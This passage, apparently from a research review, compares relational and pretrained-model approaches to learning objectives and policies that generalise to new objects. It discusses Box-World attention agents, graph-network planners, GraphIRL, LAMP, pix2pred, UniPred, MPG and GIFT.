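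The softmax turns each cell's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so each row of $A$ is a weighted average of the values of all the cells. Several copies of this step, called heads, run in parallel and can pick up different relations. A small network then updates each cell using the results.

Together, these steps form one attention block, which relates pairs of cells. The same weights apply to every pair, however far apart the cells are. Repeating the block lets the agent relate the results of earlier comparisons, as in "this key opens the box that holds that key". Finally, the agent takes the maximum of each feature over all the cells and computes the probability of each action.

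### Box-World

Zambaldi and colleagues tested the agent in Box-World, a 12-by-12-pixel room with coloured keys and locked boxes. Each box is a pair of pixels. The right one shows the colour of the lock, and the left one shows the contents, usually another key. A key opens a lock of the same colour and works only once. The agent has to reach a gem in one of the boxes, and only one sequence of boxes leads there. If it opens a box on a false branch, it can no longer finish the level.

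Training levels had one to four boxes on the way to the gem and up to four false branches. The agent solved more than 98% of these levels. A control agent with extra convolutional layers in place of attention solved fewer than 75%. One attention block was enough when the false branches were one box long, but branches of three boxes required more blocks.

Zambaldi and colleagues then tested both agents on new kinds of level without further training.

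| Test | Levels solved with attention | Levels solved without attention |
|---|---|---|
| 6 boxes on the path | more than 88% | 5% |
| 8 boxes on the path | more than 88% | 0% |
| 10 boxes on the path | more than 88% | 0% |
| New pairs of key and lock | 97% | 13% |

The new pairs had appeared during training, but only on false branches, so the agent had never needed them to reach the gem.

The attention weights help explain the results. In one head, each key gave most of its weight to the locks it could open. Keys still gave weight to the right locks when the researchers replaced the matching colours of keys and locks with arbitrary codes, so the pattern does not depend on a key and its lock sharing a colour.

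However, a longer path is not quite the same as a larger set of entities, because the room stays the same size and attention always runs over the same number of cells, regardless of how many boxes they contain. The agent also may not need to trace a whole chain of ten boxes. Each box it opens shortens the remaining chain, and if the false branches are no longer than in training, looking a few boxes ahead is enough to avoid them.

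The benefit of attention also depends on the task. In seven short games from StarCraft II, a strategy video game, the relational agent outscored the control agent in five, tied in one and scored lower in one. Most of the gaps were small, such as 303 points against 295.

### What the agent does without

MEIP and the Box-World agent need different things from their designers.

| | MEIP | Box-World agent |
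|---|---|---|
| Entities | A hand-written parser finds them | Every cell of the picture is one |
| Relations | The designer lists them | The agent learns them |
| Complex concepts | A search combines relations using a grammar | Repeated attention blocks combine them |
| Effects of actions | The designer supplies a model | The agent has no model |
| Objective | The learner infers it from demonstrations | The designer supplies a reward |

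The first three rows support the case against hand-written vocabularies. Zambaldi and colleagues assume only that an entity is something at a particular place. That assumption suits a key that fills one pixel, but the hem of a shirt would cover many cells, and the network would have to learn that they belong together.

The last two rows show how much Box-World differs from the problem Xie and colleagues set. The agent received a reward for its task, so it did not infer an objective from anyone's behaviour. Its policy generalised, but Natarajan and colleagues had already shown that relational policies could generalise to more blocks. The agent also cannot replan. If keys began to break one time in three, MEIP's planner could use a new model with the old ranking, but the Box-World agent would have to train again.

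### Long chains in still pictures

Klinger, Adjodah and colleagues (2020) got much worse results in *A Study of Compositional Generalization in Neural Models* with a simplified Box-World, which they turned into a picture classification task. Each picture showed a chain of keys and locks that leads to the gem, a chain that breaks off, or just a coloured square. They trained five networks on chains of length one and two, then tested them on lengths three and five.

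No network did well. F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms and equal 1 for a perfect classifier, were around 0.6 for chains of length three and slightly lower for length five. The best network, WReN, was designed to extract relations, but it classified most of the broken chains of length five as complete. PrediNet, which extracts relations with attention, did poorly. ResNet, an ordinary image classifier, did best on an easier task with rows of red and blue squares.

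Klinger and colleagues did not test Zambaldi and colleagues' agent, and their networks trained on two chain lengths instead of four. A classifier also has to check the whole chain from one picture, whereas the agent gets a new picture after every move. Acting in steps can't fully explain the difference, because the control agent in Box-World also acted in steps and failed. But attention may work on long chains only when the task breaks them into short pieces.

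### What graph networks can express

Researchers in automated planning have studied an easier case, closer to MEIP, in which the network is given the relations and only has to learn how to use them. Such a network could replace the grammar and the computationally intensive search for concepts, but not the vocabulary.

Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2021), in *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks*, trained such a network to predict the number of steps left to a goal. It stores a list of numbers $f(o)$ for each object $o$. In every round, each true fact $q$, such as on(a, b), produces a message $m_{q,o}$ for each object it mentions, and the objects update their lists:

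$$f_{i+1}(o) = \text{update}\Big(f_i(o),\ \text{combine}\{m_{q,o} : q \text{ mentions } o\}\Big)$$

After 30 rounds, the network adds up the results for all objects and turns the total into a prediction. It uses the same update for every object, so a new block requires no change to the design. The agent uses an action model to list the possible next states and moves to the one with the lowest prediction.

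The training problems were small enough for a search program to find the shortest solutions. In the blocks tasks, for example, the network trained with at most nine blocks and was tested with 12 to 17. Across 11 tasks, it solved all 306 test problems, 300 of them in the fewest possible steps. This version combined messages with a smooth maximum, while a version that added them up found the shortest solution to only 242 problems.

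The six longer solutions all came from a task in which several vehicles each have their own map. Ståhlberg and colleagues therefore built a simpler task with robot vacuum cleaners. The network found the shortest solution to all 20 problems when the robots shared a map, but to only one when each robot had its own.

This failure reflects a limit on what graph networks can compute. Standard ones can express roughly what fits into $C_2$, which is first-order logic with two variables and counting. "Exactly one block rests on the floor" fits. But suppose keys and locks have shapes, and the shapes are objects too. Then "key $k$ opens lock $l$" means

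$$\exists s\,[\text{key}(k,s) \wedge \text{lock}(l,s)]$$

which needs a third variable for the shape. The vacuum task likewise involves a robot, its location and the next location. Box-World avoids the difficulty because colour is a property of a cell, so comparing two cells is enough.

A designer can supply the missing relations by hand. In *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022) added derived facts to the state, for example by chaining one relation with another, and found that graph networks could then solve tasks beyond $C_2$. But someone has to know which facts are missing, as with MEIP's vocabulary.

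Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2024), in *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains*, automate this step. Their extended network stores a list of numbers for each pair of objects rather than each object. It also receives facts that link the pairs (a, b) and (b, c) to the pair (a, c). Storing every triple would be more powerful but quickly becomes impractical, because 50 objects form 125,000 triples but only 2,500 pairs.

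The table shows the share of larger test problems that each network solved. The Edge Transformer also stores pairs but combines information with attention.

| Task | Original graph network | Extended network | Edge Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering packages between cities | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Fetching keys to open doors | 45% | 75% | 5% |
| Visiting every cell, described by coordinates | 25% | 100% | 15% |
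| Carrying balls with two grippers | 100% | 61% | 22% |

The first three tasks need more than $C_2$, and the extended network does much better on them. It does worse on the last, which the original network could already express. Ståhlberg and colleagues attribute the worse result to the many extra messages, which slow training. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (2026) also describes more expressive networks as difficult to train and needing a lot of data.

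The Edge Transformer is in theory expressive enough for the first three tasks, so its failure must have another cause. Ståhlberg and colleagues attribute it to the softmax. If one object has a relevance score of 3 and all the others have a score of 0, the relevant object gets 69% of the weight when there are ten objects but only 41% when there are 30. The later layers then receive values unlike those in training. This problem could not appear in Box-World because its number of cells never changes.

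*Relational GNNs Cannot Learn C2 Features for Planning* (Chen, 2025) disputes even the claim that the original network can express everything in $C_2$. Its counterexample has two objects, a and b, and one relation, q. The goal is to make both q(a, b) and q(b, a) true. In one state, q(a, a) and q(b, b) are true, so the goal is two steps away. In the other, the goal has already been reached. If both objects start with the same numbers, they receive the same messages in both states, so the network gives both states the same value.

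Chen confirmed this by training the network on only these two states, whose correct values are 2 and 0. The average error never fell below 1, the error a network gets by predicting 1 for both. However, the 2021 design fills half of each object's starting list with random numbers, which would distinguish a from b, so the counterexample seems to apply only to versions that start every object at zero. Chen also points to an alternative that treats objects as nodes and relations as labelled edges in both directions, which matches $C_2$ more closely. Either way, how the designer encodes the relations affects what the network can learn.

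### More objects than in training

Robots and video games are a harder test because the agent has to perceive or handle objects as well as reason about them. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, observe that object-centric agents need a different representation for each kind of task. Their method keeps the image but masks everything except the relevant objects. On Atari games, this made agents more robust to unfamiliar visual changes and let them learn from less experience. The method makes weaker use of objects than MEIP does, because it removes distractions without describing how the remaining objects are related.

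*Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem* (Mattes, Abdeldayem et al., 2026) directly tests how performance changes with the number of objects. Mattes, Abdeldayem and colleagues report that earlier robot policies that learn the whole movement complete at most 75% of tasks with six objects and at most 36% with eight. In their own cube-arranging tests, a transformer that treats each cube as an entity failed even with the numbers of cubes it had trained on, when given the same amount of training as their method.

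WAVE starts from a fixed skill that can move one cube to its goal. One learned policy chooses the next cube, and the skill receives a description of the scene that includes no other cubes. This isn't enough by itself, because the arm may hit the omitted cubes. Even with a sensible order of cubes written by hand, the unmodified skill never completed a task with three cubes.

A second learned policy therefore adjusts every number that goes into the skill and every command that comes out. It replaces each value $z$ with $mz + o$, so setting $m = 1$ and $o = 0$ leaves the value unchanged, while setting $m = 0$ replaces it with $o$. The policy's input includes a local description of the other cubes, which it combines by taking the minimum of their scores, so a neighbour five centimetres away has the same effect among three cubes as among 30.

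WAVE trained with at most nine cubes and worked with up to 30 on one of its robots. The result supports a relational design, but one much more specific than letting every entity attend to every other. Mattes and colleagues fixed in advance how many objects the skill handles at a time and which feature of a crowd matters. They also gave the system the position and goal of every cube.

They also make a point that favours Xie and colleagues' approach. They note that planners with a known symbolic model can easily handle more objects, because the search works with any number of them. The difficulty arises when a network has to learn the movements.

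### Relational networks inside the reward

All these networks learn how to act for a known reward or goal. Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos*, instead make a relational network part of the reward function. Their method, GraphIRL, learns from videos of people doing a task, without a record of their actions.

An existing object detector draws a box around each object in each frame. The network describes an object by its box and its distances from the other objects, adds a term for its interaction with each of them, and averages the results over the objects. This gives a summary $\psi$ of the frame. Training aligns the videos in time: starting from a frame in one video, the closest frame in a second video should lead back to the same point in the first. The reward for a new frame $x$ is then

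$$r(x) = -\frac{1}{c}\lVert \psi(x) - g\rVert^2$$

where $g$ summarises the final frames of the demonstrations and $c$ sets the scale. The reward rises as the scene comes to resemble a finished task.

In a simulated task of pushing a cube to a target, robots trained with GraphIRL's learned reward succeeded 80% of the time. When Kumar and colleagues replaced its interaction network with one that received all the objects' bounding boxes as a single list, success fell to 61%. This is direct evidence that a relational bias can improve a learned reward. On a real robot, with only 15 pushing trials per method, GraphIRL succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 47% for a hand-written reward and 27% for XIRL, which learns from whole images.

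The transfer tests changed the appearance of the scene, the robot's body and the positions of objects. They did not add objects, which the published design would have trouble handling. Each object's description includes its distances from the others, so a fourth object would make every description longer than the network was built to take.

A more flexible description would still leave open how to pool the objects. In the ritual from Xie and colleagues' experiments, the chief picks all five torches and four of the five pieces of clay. Suppose a network gives each picked object a 1 and each remaining object a 0, pools these numbers for each kind of object, and rewards the host for matching the pooled values at the end of the demonstrations. The test has six objects of each kind, so the right answer is six torches and four pieces of clay.

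| Pooling | Torches picked in the test | Clay picked in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5 (wrong) | 4 (right) |
| Average | 6 (right) | 5 (wrong) |
| Maximum | any number from 1 to 6 | any number from 1 to 6 |

The average for clay in the demonstrations is 0.8, and five out of six is the closest match. No single choice works for both materials. The designer's choice of how to pool is also a choice of quantifier, though usually an unstated one. A sum acts like "the number of", a maximum acts like "some", and an average of 1 means "all".

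A network could compute all three and learn which to use, but a relational bias can't determine whether the chief wanted five torches or all of them. Learning that still requires demonstrations with different numbers of objects.

GraphIRL's reward is also Markovian, so a finished shirt earns the same reward whatever the order of the folds. *GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) takes some account of order by dividing tasks into stages. Its reward also measures the distance to a finished scene, and it tends to jump when an important step in a long demonstration is complete. The system cuts the demonstrations at these jumps, learns a separate reward and policy for each stage, and runs the policies in sequence. It averaged 74.4% success on four long robot tasks, about 35 percentage points more than the best competing learned method.

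The sequence of stages acts as a simple memory, much like a reward machine whose nodes form a line. Like MEIP, the system repeats the demonstrated order whether or not the demonstrator cared about it.

Protopapa and colleagues also build in an assumption about which objects matter. When pooling, the network ignores the robot and gives extra weight to any object that has moved:

$$w = \big(1 + (\alpha - 1)\cdot\text{moved}\big)\,(1 - \text{robot})$$

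Here "moved" and "robot" are each 1 or 0, and α is the weight of an object that has moved. This weighting suits a task like putting shoes in a box. It is less suitable for a rule such as "don't bump into the table", because the table never moves in a good demonstration and so gets the lower weight.

A neural reward can also generalise without relational structure. Szot and colleagues argue in *BC-IRL* (2023) that maximum-entropy methods tend to learn rewards that fit the demonstrated states too closely. Their method instead adjusts the reward until a policy trained on it behaves like the demonstrator. In its harder tests of generalisation, it succeeded more than twice as often as the methods they compared it with, but those tests did not vary the number of objects. A better training objective can help a reward apply to unfamiliar states of the same kind, but a network with a fixed list of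 inputs still has no input for a new object.

### Keeping the history but not the objects

Xie and his co-workers did not combine MEIP with a relational network in their next step. The model that Qin and colleagues built in 2023, LanMDP, drops lifted concepts. It combines the history-dependent policy from their curve-drawing test, $p_\alpha$, with a second network, $p_\beta$, that predicts the next state:

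$$p(\text{sequence}) = p(s_0)\prod_t p_\alpha(a_t \mid s_0,\dots,s_t)\; p_\beta(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The demonstrations contain only states, so the model has to infer the actions. It learns to predict what actions do from the agent's own practice, so nobody has to write an action model by hand. This takes a lot of experience. For two simulated walking and hopping robots, the agent first collected 200,000 steps of random movement.

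Qin and colleagues tested LanMDP on five standard control tasks, with ten demonstrations of each. It performed about as well as behaviour cloning, even though the cloned policies had access to the demonstrator's actions. On the hopping task, LanMDP scored 3,045 and behaviour cloning 3,083. Giving the policy two or three states of history instead of one made little difference, because the current state in these tasks contains everything the agent needs.

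Each of these tests took place in the environment of the demonstrations, so they say nothing about transfer. There are also reasons to expect difficulty. The state is a fixed list of numbers, such as the 18 that describe the walking robot, with no way to represent an additional object. And the objective that Qin and colleagues derive from the model depends on the old environment. It rewards each new state by how probable it was:

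$$r(s_{t+1};\, s_0,\dots,s_t) = \log\int p_\alpha(a\mid s_0,\dots,s_t)\;p_\beta(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a)\,da$$

In the example of the robot arm that can reach a tower by a direct path or a detour, suppose the demonstrator takes the detour once in 1,000 times when the gripper is firm. Starting the detour then earns log 0.001, or about −6.9. With a worn gripper that drops the block half the time, the direct path still earns about −1.2 on average, since success earns log 0.9 and a drop earns log 0.1. A planner that keeps this reward will stay on the direct path, although the detour is now better. The reward mostly measures resemblance to the demonstrator, as the shaped reward did in the same example.

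LanMDP thus removes one of MEIP's assumptions, the supplied action model, at the cost of the part that could handle new objects.

### Dividing the work between designer and network

Xie and colleagues transferred a learned objective to a world with one more object of each kind, after supplying the relations and the action model. Relational networks have worked after much larger changes, from four boxes to ten and from nine cubes to 30, but with the reward or goal supplied. The network results are good evidence that networks can replace some hand-written relations and concepts in a policy, but they do not show the same for an inferred objective. One useful experiment would be to learn a graph-based reward from videos of people unstacking four and five blocks, then test it with six, as Munzer and colleagues did with relational trees.

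A designer can also hand over only part of the job. Payani and Fekri (2020), in *Incorporating Relational Background Knowledge into Reinforcement Learning via Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming*, let the designer choose the predicates while a network learns from images which of them are true. The system then learns logical rules for acting. Each possible condition $x_i$ in a rule has a truth value between 0 and 1 and an adjustable weight $m_i$, and the rule's truth value is

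$$\prod_i \big(1 - m_i(1 - x_i)\big)$$

If $m_i$ is 0, the condition has no effect. If $m_i$ is 1, the rule can be true only when the condition is true. Because the weights can take any value between 0 and 1, ordinary gradient training can adjust the rules and the image network together.

This design would let a method like MEIP do without a hand-written parser, but it still depends on a good choice of predicates. In a block-stacking task, Payani and Fekri thought the relation "on" was too difficult for the network to learn directly from pictures, so they had it learn each block's horizontal and vertical position. They then wrote the rule that one block is on another if it is in the same column and one step higher.

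## Can learned abstractions and pretrained models supply the priors?

Payani and Fekri's network learned from pictures which relations hold, but its designers chose the relations. Some newer systems learn the relations too, and others learn the action model or part of the objective. They all still need a prior, which is whatever makes a learner favour one explanation over another when both fit the data. MEIP's prior is a grammar and a short vocabulary that anyone can read. A pretrained model can save the designer from writing a prior, but its own prior lies in billions of weights and in the huge body of text and images that shaped them, which nobody can read in full.

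### Finding relations in recorded movements

*From Reals to Logic and Back* (Shah, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) presents LAMP, a system that starts from recordings of where a robot and the objects around it were at each moment. The recordings have no labels for relations or actions.

LAMP finds relations by looking at each object's position and orientation relative to another object. When a gripper picks up cups from all over a table, its place in the room is different each time, but its place relative to the cup is nearly the same at the moment of grasping. LAMP searches for regions of relative poses like this one. Roughly, it scores a region ρ by

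$$\mu(\rho) = \frac{\text{fraction of demonstrations that pass through } \rho}{\text{volume of } \rho}$$

A region that fills 1% of the space but appears in 80% of the demonstrations scores 80. Each region with a high enough score becomes a relation, which holds between two objects when their relative pose lies inside that region. LAMP pools recordings of all objects of the same type, so a relation learned from two planks applies to any two planks.

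To learn actions, LAMP next rewrites each recording as a sequence of sets of relations and groups the moments at which the same relations change. Each group becomes an action. The change is its effect, and its preconditions are the relations that held before every instance. For example, one learned action lays a plank parallel to another, and it requires the gripper to be holding the first plank and the second to be in place already. An ordinary planner can then combine these actions, and the robot carries out each one by picking a pose from the relevant region.

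In a task where a robot builds structures from planks, LAMP learned from 50 recordings with one or two planks. About half of the recordings showed random movements that didn't reach the goal. LAMP then solved every test problem, using 3 to 24 planks and a full robot arm, although the recordings showed only a floating gripper. With 20 recordings it solved 92% of the test problems, and with 10 it solved none.

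LAMP also kept learning during the tests. When it couldn't find a plan, it dropped part of the goal until it could, then added the missing relations to its vocabulary. The success rate is therefore for a system that adapts to its test problems and did not get all of its relations from the demonstrations alone.

LAMP's prior is easy to inspect because it treats a relative pose as a useful relation if it occurs often in the recordings. This suits building and packing but misses rules about avoidance. When someone keeps a cup away from a laptop, the recordings rarely show the cup near it, so a search for frequent poses doesn't find the rule. The designer still supplies the types of object, their shapes and poses, and the goal of each problem.

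### Asking a pretrained model for relations

Many useful relations aren't poses. A robot that makes juice needs to know whether the juicer is open, and one that wipes tables needs to know which object is the eraser. Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Predicates*, get such concepts from a vision-language model. Their system, pix2pred, works in four steps:

1. It shows the model the pictures from each demonstration, with the names of the actions and short descriptions of the objects, and asks for facts that might matter.
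2. It replaces the objects' names with variables, so that a fact about one coffee table becomes a relation for any table.
3. It asks the model whether each relation holds in each picture.
4. It searches for a small set of relations that would have let a planner solve the demonstrated tasks efficiently.

The last step is essential. In most of the test domains, the model proposed more than 100 relations, and a version that kept them all failed completely. Having the model choose the best relations also worked less well than the search.

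On a real robot, pix2pred learned to clean tables from six human demonstrations and to operate a juicer from ten. In 15 test situations for each task, with new objects, rooms or goals, it produced a correct plan 15 times for cleaning and 10 times for juice. A vision-language model that planned directly from the same demonstrations did so 11 and 5 times. In simulated burger-making, about half the test problems started with the robot already holding something, which never happened in the demonstrations. The direct planner failed to put the object down before picking up another. Pix2pred had invented the relation "hand empty", so its planner handled these cases.

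Athalye and colleagues inspected the failures on the real robot and found that every one came from the vision-language model misjudging a relation in a test picture, while the learned relations and actions were good enough.

UniPred (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*) leaves that judgement to classifiers trained on the demonstrations. A language model only guesses how each action would change a relation. For example, it might guess that picking up a toy makes "on the table" false and that pushing the box leaves it unchanged. These guesses provide labels for the states before and after each action, and a small neural network learns to predict the labels. If a guess is wrong, the network usually can't fit the labels, and UniPred reports the error to the language model so it can revise the guess.

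The table shows how LAMP and UniPred did when the tests had more objects than the demonstrations.

| System | Task | Objects in demonstrations | Objects in tests | Test problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMP | Building with planks | 1–2 | 3–24 | 100% |
| LAMP | Delivering items in a café | 1 | 3–8 | 100% |
| LAMP | Packing cans | 1 | 2–4 | 96% |
| UniPred | Building two-level towers | 4–5 | 6–7 | 82% |
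| UniPred | Pointing satellites at targets | 2 satellites, 2 targets | 3 of each | 95% |
| UniPred | Packing toys and wiping the table | 2 toys | 3 toys | 93% |

A graph network that copied the demonstrations solved 39% of the tower problems and 12% of the satellite problems, although it had fitted the training problems well.

Wang and colleagues also compared UniPred with pix2pred on photographs of a table to clear and wipe. UniPred planned correctly in 92% of the test cases. Pix2pred did so in 33% even when given the right relations, and in 73% when also given some of the correct labels. Here too, recognising relations was harder than naming them. The vision-language model was GPT-4o, and later models are much better, so current systems may well make fewer such mistakes.

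The choice of pretrained model affects how well UniPred generalises. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a model from the Qwen family, success on the satellite tests fell from 95% to 82%, with the same kind of demonstrations. A designer could not have predicted this drop from the demonstrations. But an older system without a language model did almost as well as UniPred on the photographs once it had UniPred's method for handling statements such as "no toy is on the table". The language model mainly saved time. UniPred learned the tower task in 1.1 hours, while the older system took 3.6.

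A designer can at least read the relations that pix2pred keeps, because they have names such as "no objects on top". *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) points out that relations existing only as neural networks are harder to interpret, and warns that vision-language models can be unreliable when judging a logically complex concept in one step. It instead asks them only about simple relations and combines the answers with logical rules. In *ExoPredicator* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro proposes relations and writes programs to test them. This avoids the problem of recognition because the robot already has every measurement those programs need.

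These systems reduce the work of writing a vocabulary and an action model, but they don't infer an objective, because each problem comes with its goal. They also choose relations that are useful for planning, which can leave out things the demonstrator cares about. For example, a toy's colour doesn't affect whether a robot can pack it, but a person who always packs the red toys first may care about colour. To build an objective from invented relations, a learner would have to keep those that explain the person's choices, as MEIP's search is meant to do.

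### Borrowing a reward from related tasks

Someone who has watched ten household chores already has a good idea of what people tend to want in the eleventh. Researchers began to build this kind of prior into IRL around 2018, using meta-learning, in which a system practises learning on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) searches for initial reward weights $\theta_0$ from which a single correction is enough:

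$$\theta_i = \theta_0 - \alpha\nabla L_i(\theta_0)$$

Here $L_i$ measures how badly the reward explains a few demonstrations of task $i$, and α sets the size of the correction. PEMIRL, another method from 2019, uses one reward function for all tasks and infers the task from a demonstration.

PEMIRL has to practise in the environments of all the earlier tasks. That is often impossible, since a laboratory may have recordings of cleaning in many homes but can't rebuild the homes. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, need only the recordings of the related tasks, plus a few demonstrations of the new task and the chance to practise it. Their method, MPG, learns a reward in two parts:

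$$\tilde R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = d(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,[\,p(s_t) - p(s_{t+1})\,]$$

The first part, $d$, is a classifier that takes one demonstration of a task, a state and an action, and estimates whether an expert at that task would take that action in that state. It trains on all the tasks at once, with actions from other tasks and the agent's own attempts as negative examples.

The second part guides the agent back when it strays. The function $p$ estimates how many steps separate a state from the nearest state an expert would visit. Training makes $p$ as large as possible on the agent's states, while keeping it at 0 on the expert's states and letting it fall by at most ζ in one step. The largest function that meets both constraints measures the shortest path back to the expert's states. With the experiments' settings of ζ = 0.001 and λ = 100, each step towards those states earns a reward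 of about 0.1.

Liu and Zhang tested MPG on nine tasks, using 2 to 25 demonstrations of each. It succeeded 81.2% of the time on average, compared with 40.7% for the next-best method overall, a policy that copies the expert and takes a demonstration as an extra input. In a stacking task, the agent had 25 demonstrations of putting a purple block on a blue one and 200 for each of three other colour pairs. MPG succeeded 61.6% of the time, GAIL 25.9% and PEMIRL 0.7%, though the results varied a lot between runs.

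PEMIRL averaged 11.0% over the nine tasks, but this comparison puts it at a disadvantage. It had to spread a fixed training budget over many tasks when only one counted, and it started from scratch, while most of the other methods started from a cloned policy. MPG's advantage shrank when the new task had 200 demonstrations of its own, as one would expect if the related tasks act as a prior.

The proximity term is nearly potential shaping, with $\Phi = -\lambda p$. Without discounting it would be exactly that, and with a discount γ it adds only a penalty of $(1-\gamma)\lambda p(s_{t+1})$ for being far from the expert's states. So most of the reward's information about the task must come from $d$, which rewards actions that resemble an expert's. As in the worn gripper example, a reward for acting like the expert can favour the wrong action once the probabilities change.

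The test that Xie and colleagues proposed could not be applied to MPG, because MPG's reward trains alongside one policy and, as Liu and Zhang acknowledge, cannot be reused to train a new policy from scratch. Their own tests varied the positions of objects, the table and the arm, but the agent practised in the same environment where it would be tested. The list of state variables was also fixed, so the tests could not add an object.

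MPG's prior comes from the choice of related tasks. For the robot tasks, these were ten chores, such as closing a drawer or turning on a tap, drawn from a list of 18. A designer can read and change that list, but it doesn't show what the classifier has learned from the recordings.

### Reusing a reward through the person's intent

Suppose someone shows a robot how to pack a bag for an art class by putting in a paintbrush. The next class needs modelling clay. A reward for moving the paintbrush into the bag doesn't cover clay, and similarity to the paintbrush is a poor guide to what should replace it. A dish scrubber looks more like a paintbrush than clay does, and "toothbrush" has a more similar name.

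Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, solve this by asking a language model what the person was trying to do. They first learn an ordinary maximum-entropy IRL reward $R_\theta$ from the demonstrations and then leave it unchanged. The system makes three requests to GPT-4o:

1. **Infer the intent.** The model receives the demonstrations as text, next to default movements in the same scenes, such as the shortest path. It suggests three motives that might explain the difference, with the most likely first.
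2. **Find the relevant similarity.** The model groups the objects in the demonstrations under a yes-or-no question, such as whether something is an art supply.
3. **Match the new objects.** The model pairs each unfamiliar object with one from the demonstrations that plays the same role, or marks it as a distractor.

If $f$ is the resulting translation and ξ′ is a possible movement in the new scene, its reward is

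$$\tilde R(\xi') = R_\theta\big(f(\xi')\big)$$

In the art-class example, the robot treats the clay as if it were the paintbrush and ignores the scrubber, so the old reward favours putting the clay in the bag. Positions and movements stay as they are.

The tests covered four tabletop tasks with more than 50 new objects. The robot had to carry a mug without passing over things that water would damage, sweep paper items away from a spill, pack a backpack, and put things in a drawer. For the last two tasks, the demonstrations could reflect either of two intents, such as storing valuables or storing electronics. The main measure was how often the translated reward scored the better of two movements higher. GIFT beat the next-best method by about 7% on the first two tasks and by about 20% on the last two.

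One baseline matched objects by comparing pictures with a pretrained vision network, another compared descriptions with a language network, and a third asked GPT-4o to match the objects without telling it the intent. The third comparison is the most informative because GPT-4o has the same general knowledge with or without the intent. Without it, GPT-4o marked many relevant objects as distractors, so the demonstrations contributed something that general knowledge alone did not.

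The two simpler baselines failed as expected. They matched a broomstick or a toothbrush with the paintbrush, and a paper ring with a diamond ring, but did not identify a laptop as valuable too. Amin and colleagues even chose the similarity cut-off that worked best on the test objects, but this only traded one kind of mistake for another. On a real robot arm, GIFT favoured packing the clay and storing a phone over the misleading alternatives, though it chose among only four candidate movements at a time.

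Amin and colleagues acknowledge that GIFT's language model can pick the wrong level of generality. Putting a paintbrush in a bag fits both "pack art supplies" and "set aside painting supplies", but only the first would include clay. Munzer and colleagues met the same ambiguity with "exactly four blocks are clear", which they settled with a small decision tree, whereas GIFT leaves the choice to GPT-4o. The designers bias this choice by instructing the model to name categories and avoid naming objects. The system has no measure of confidence and never asks the person which reading is right.

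A mathematical bound in the paper gives less protection than it seems to. It limits the gap between the translated reward and $R_\theta$ applied directly to the new scene, assuming that similar states have similar rewards:

$$\big|\tilde R(\xi') - R_\theta(\xi')\big| \le L\sum_t\big(1-K(f(s'_t),s'_t)\big)$$

$K$ is the language model's similarity score, from 0 to 1, and $L$ limits how fast the reward can change. But GIFT exists because $R_\theta$ can give arbitrary values to unfamiliar objects, so staying close to $R_\theta$ doesn't guarantee staying close to what the person wants. In the experiments $K$ is always exactly 0 or 1, so even a wrong match counts as perfect.

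GIFT comes closest to Xie and colleagues' aim, because it carries a learned reward unchanged into scenes with new objects. It does not address quantities or order. Matching each new piece of clay with an old one doesn't show whether the chief in the ritual wanted four pieces or most of them, and the reward is still the usual sum of features. The experiments also assume that the robot already has a correct name for every object. Much of the prior now comes from GPT-4o, but here a person can read the sentence "pack art supplies" and check it before the robot acts on it.

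### Predicting what actions do

LAMP, pix2pred and UniPred all learn preconditions and effects, so they replace a hand-written action model as well as a vocabulary. But their models are deterministic, so in the worn gripper example, the direct path and the detour would have the same listed effect, a finished tower. A planner would take the shorter path however often the gripper dropped things. The 2012 work on slippery grippers learned probabilities, but its designers supplied the relations.

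A network trained to continue video recordings can also predict what might happen next. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a survey, describes TADreamer, which generates a video of a robot reaching its destination, reconstructs the route from it, and fits that route to measurements of the real space before planning. It needs this fitting step because a plausible video can show a movement that the real room doesn't allow. GAVEL, another system in the survey, checks each plan against an explicit graph of preconditions, effects and likely locations, and repairs any step that breaks a rule. This graph resembles the action model that MEIP's designer supplies.

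According to the survey, a video model that learns a task from a single demonstration must use the robot's current progress to find the relevant part of the demonstration. It must also let the demonstration change its prediction when the scene suggests a more familiar continuation. Suppose nearly everyone in the training videos folds the left sleeve first, but the demonstrator starts with the right. A model with a strong enough prior will predict the left sleeve anyway.

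This example also shows why it is hard to learn an action model from video of people. An action model should predict what would happen if the robot folded the body first. Recordings of people mostly show what they chose to do, so a body-first fold looks improbable even though the cloth allows it. LanMDP's reward had a similar flaw, since it scored each state by its probability under the old behaviour. A network that takes the robot's intended action as an input can separate what an action would do from how often people choose it, provided its training data include unusual actions. Even then, it will have learned how often the grippers in its videos dropped things, and only recent experience with this gripper can correct that.

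*Decompose and Reorganize* (2026) argues that a robot can rely on a pretrained model's knowledge only after that knowledge is translated into structured actions that can be checked physically. Its system checks whether the arm can reach each position and whether a learned movement is safe there. If either check fails, the planner adds further movements.

An agent could also work out an unfamiliar environment for itself. *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests this ability. The games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out.

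An agent with this ability might not need a hand-written action model, at least in worlds where it can experiment safely. But the games involve no demonstrator, and they confirm when the player has completed a level, so an agent soon finds out if it has guessed the goal wrongly. Experimenting with a shirt can teach a robot how silk slides, but not how the owner likes the shirt folded.

### Language models trained on examples of good behaviour

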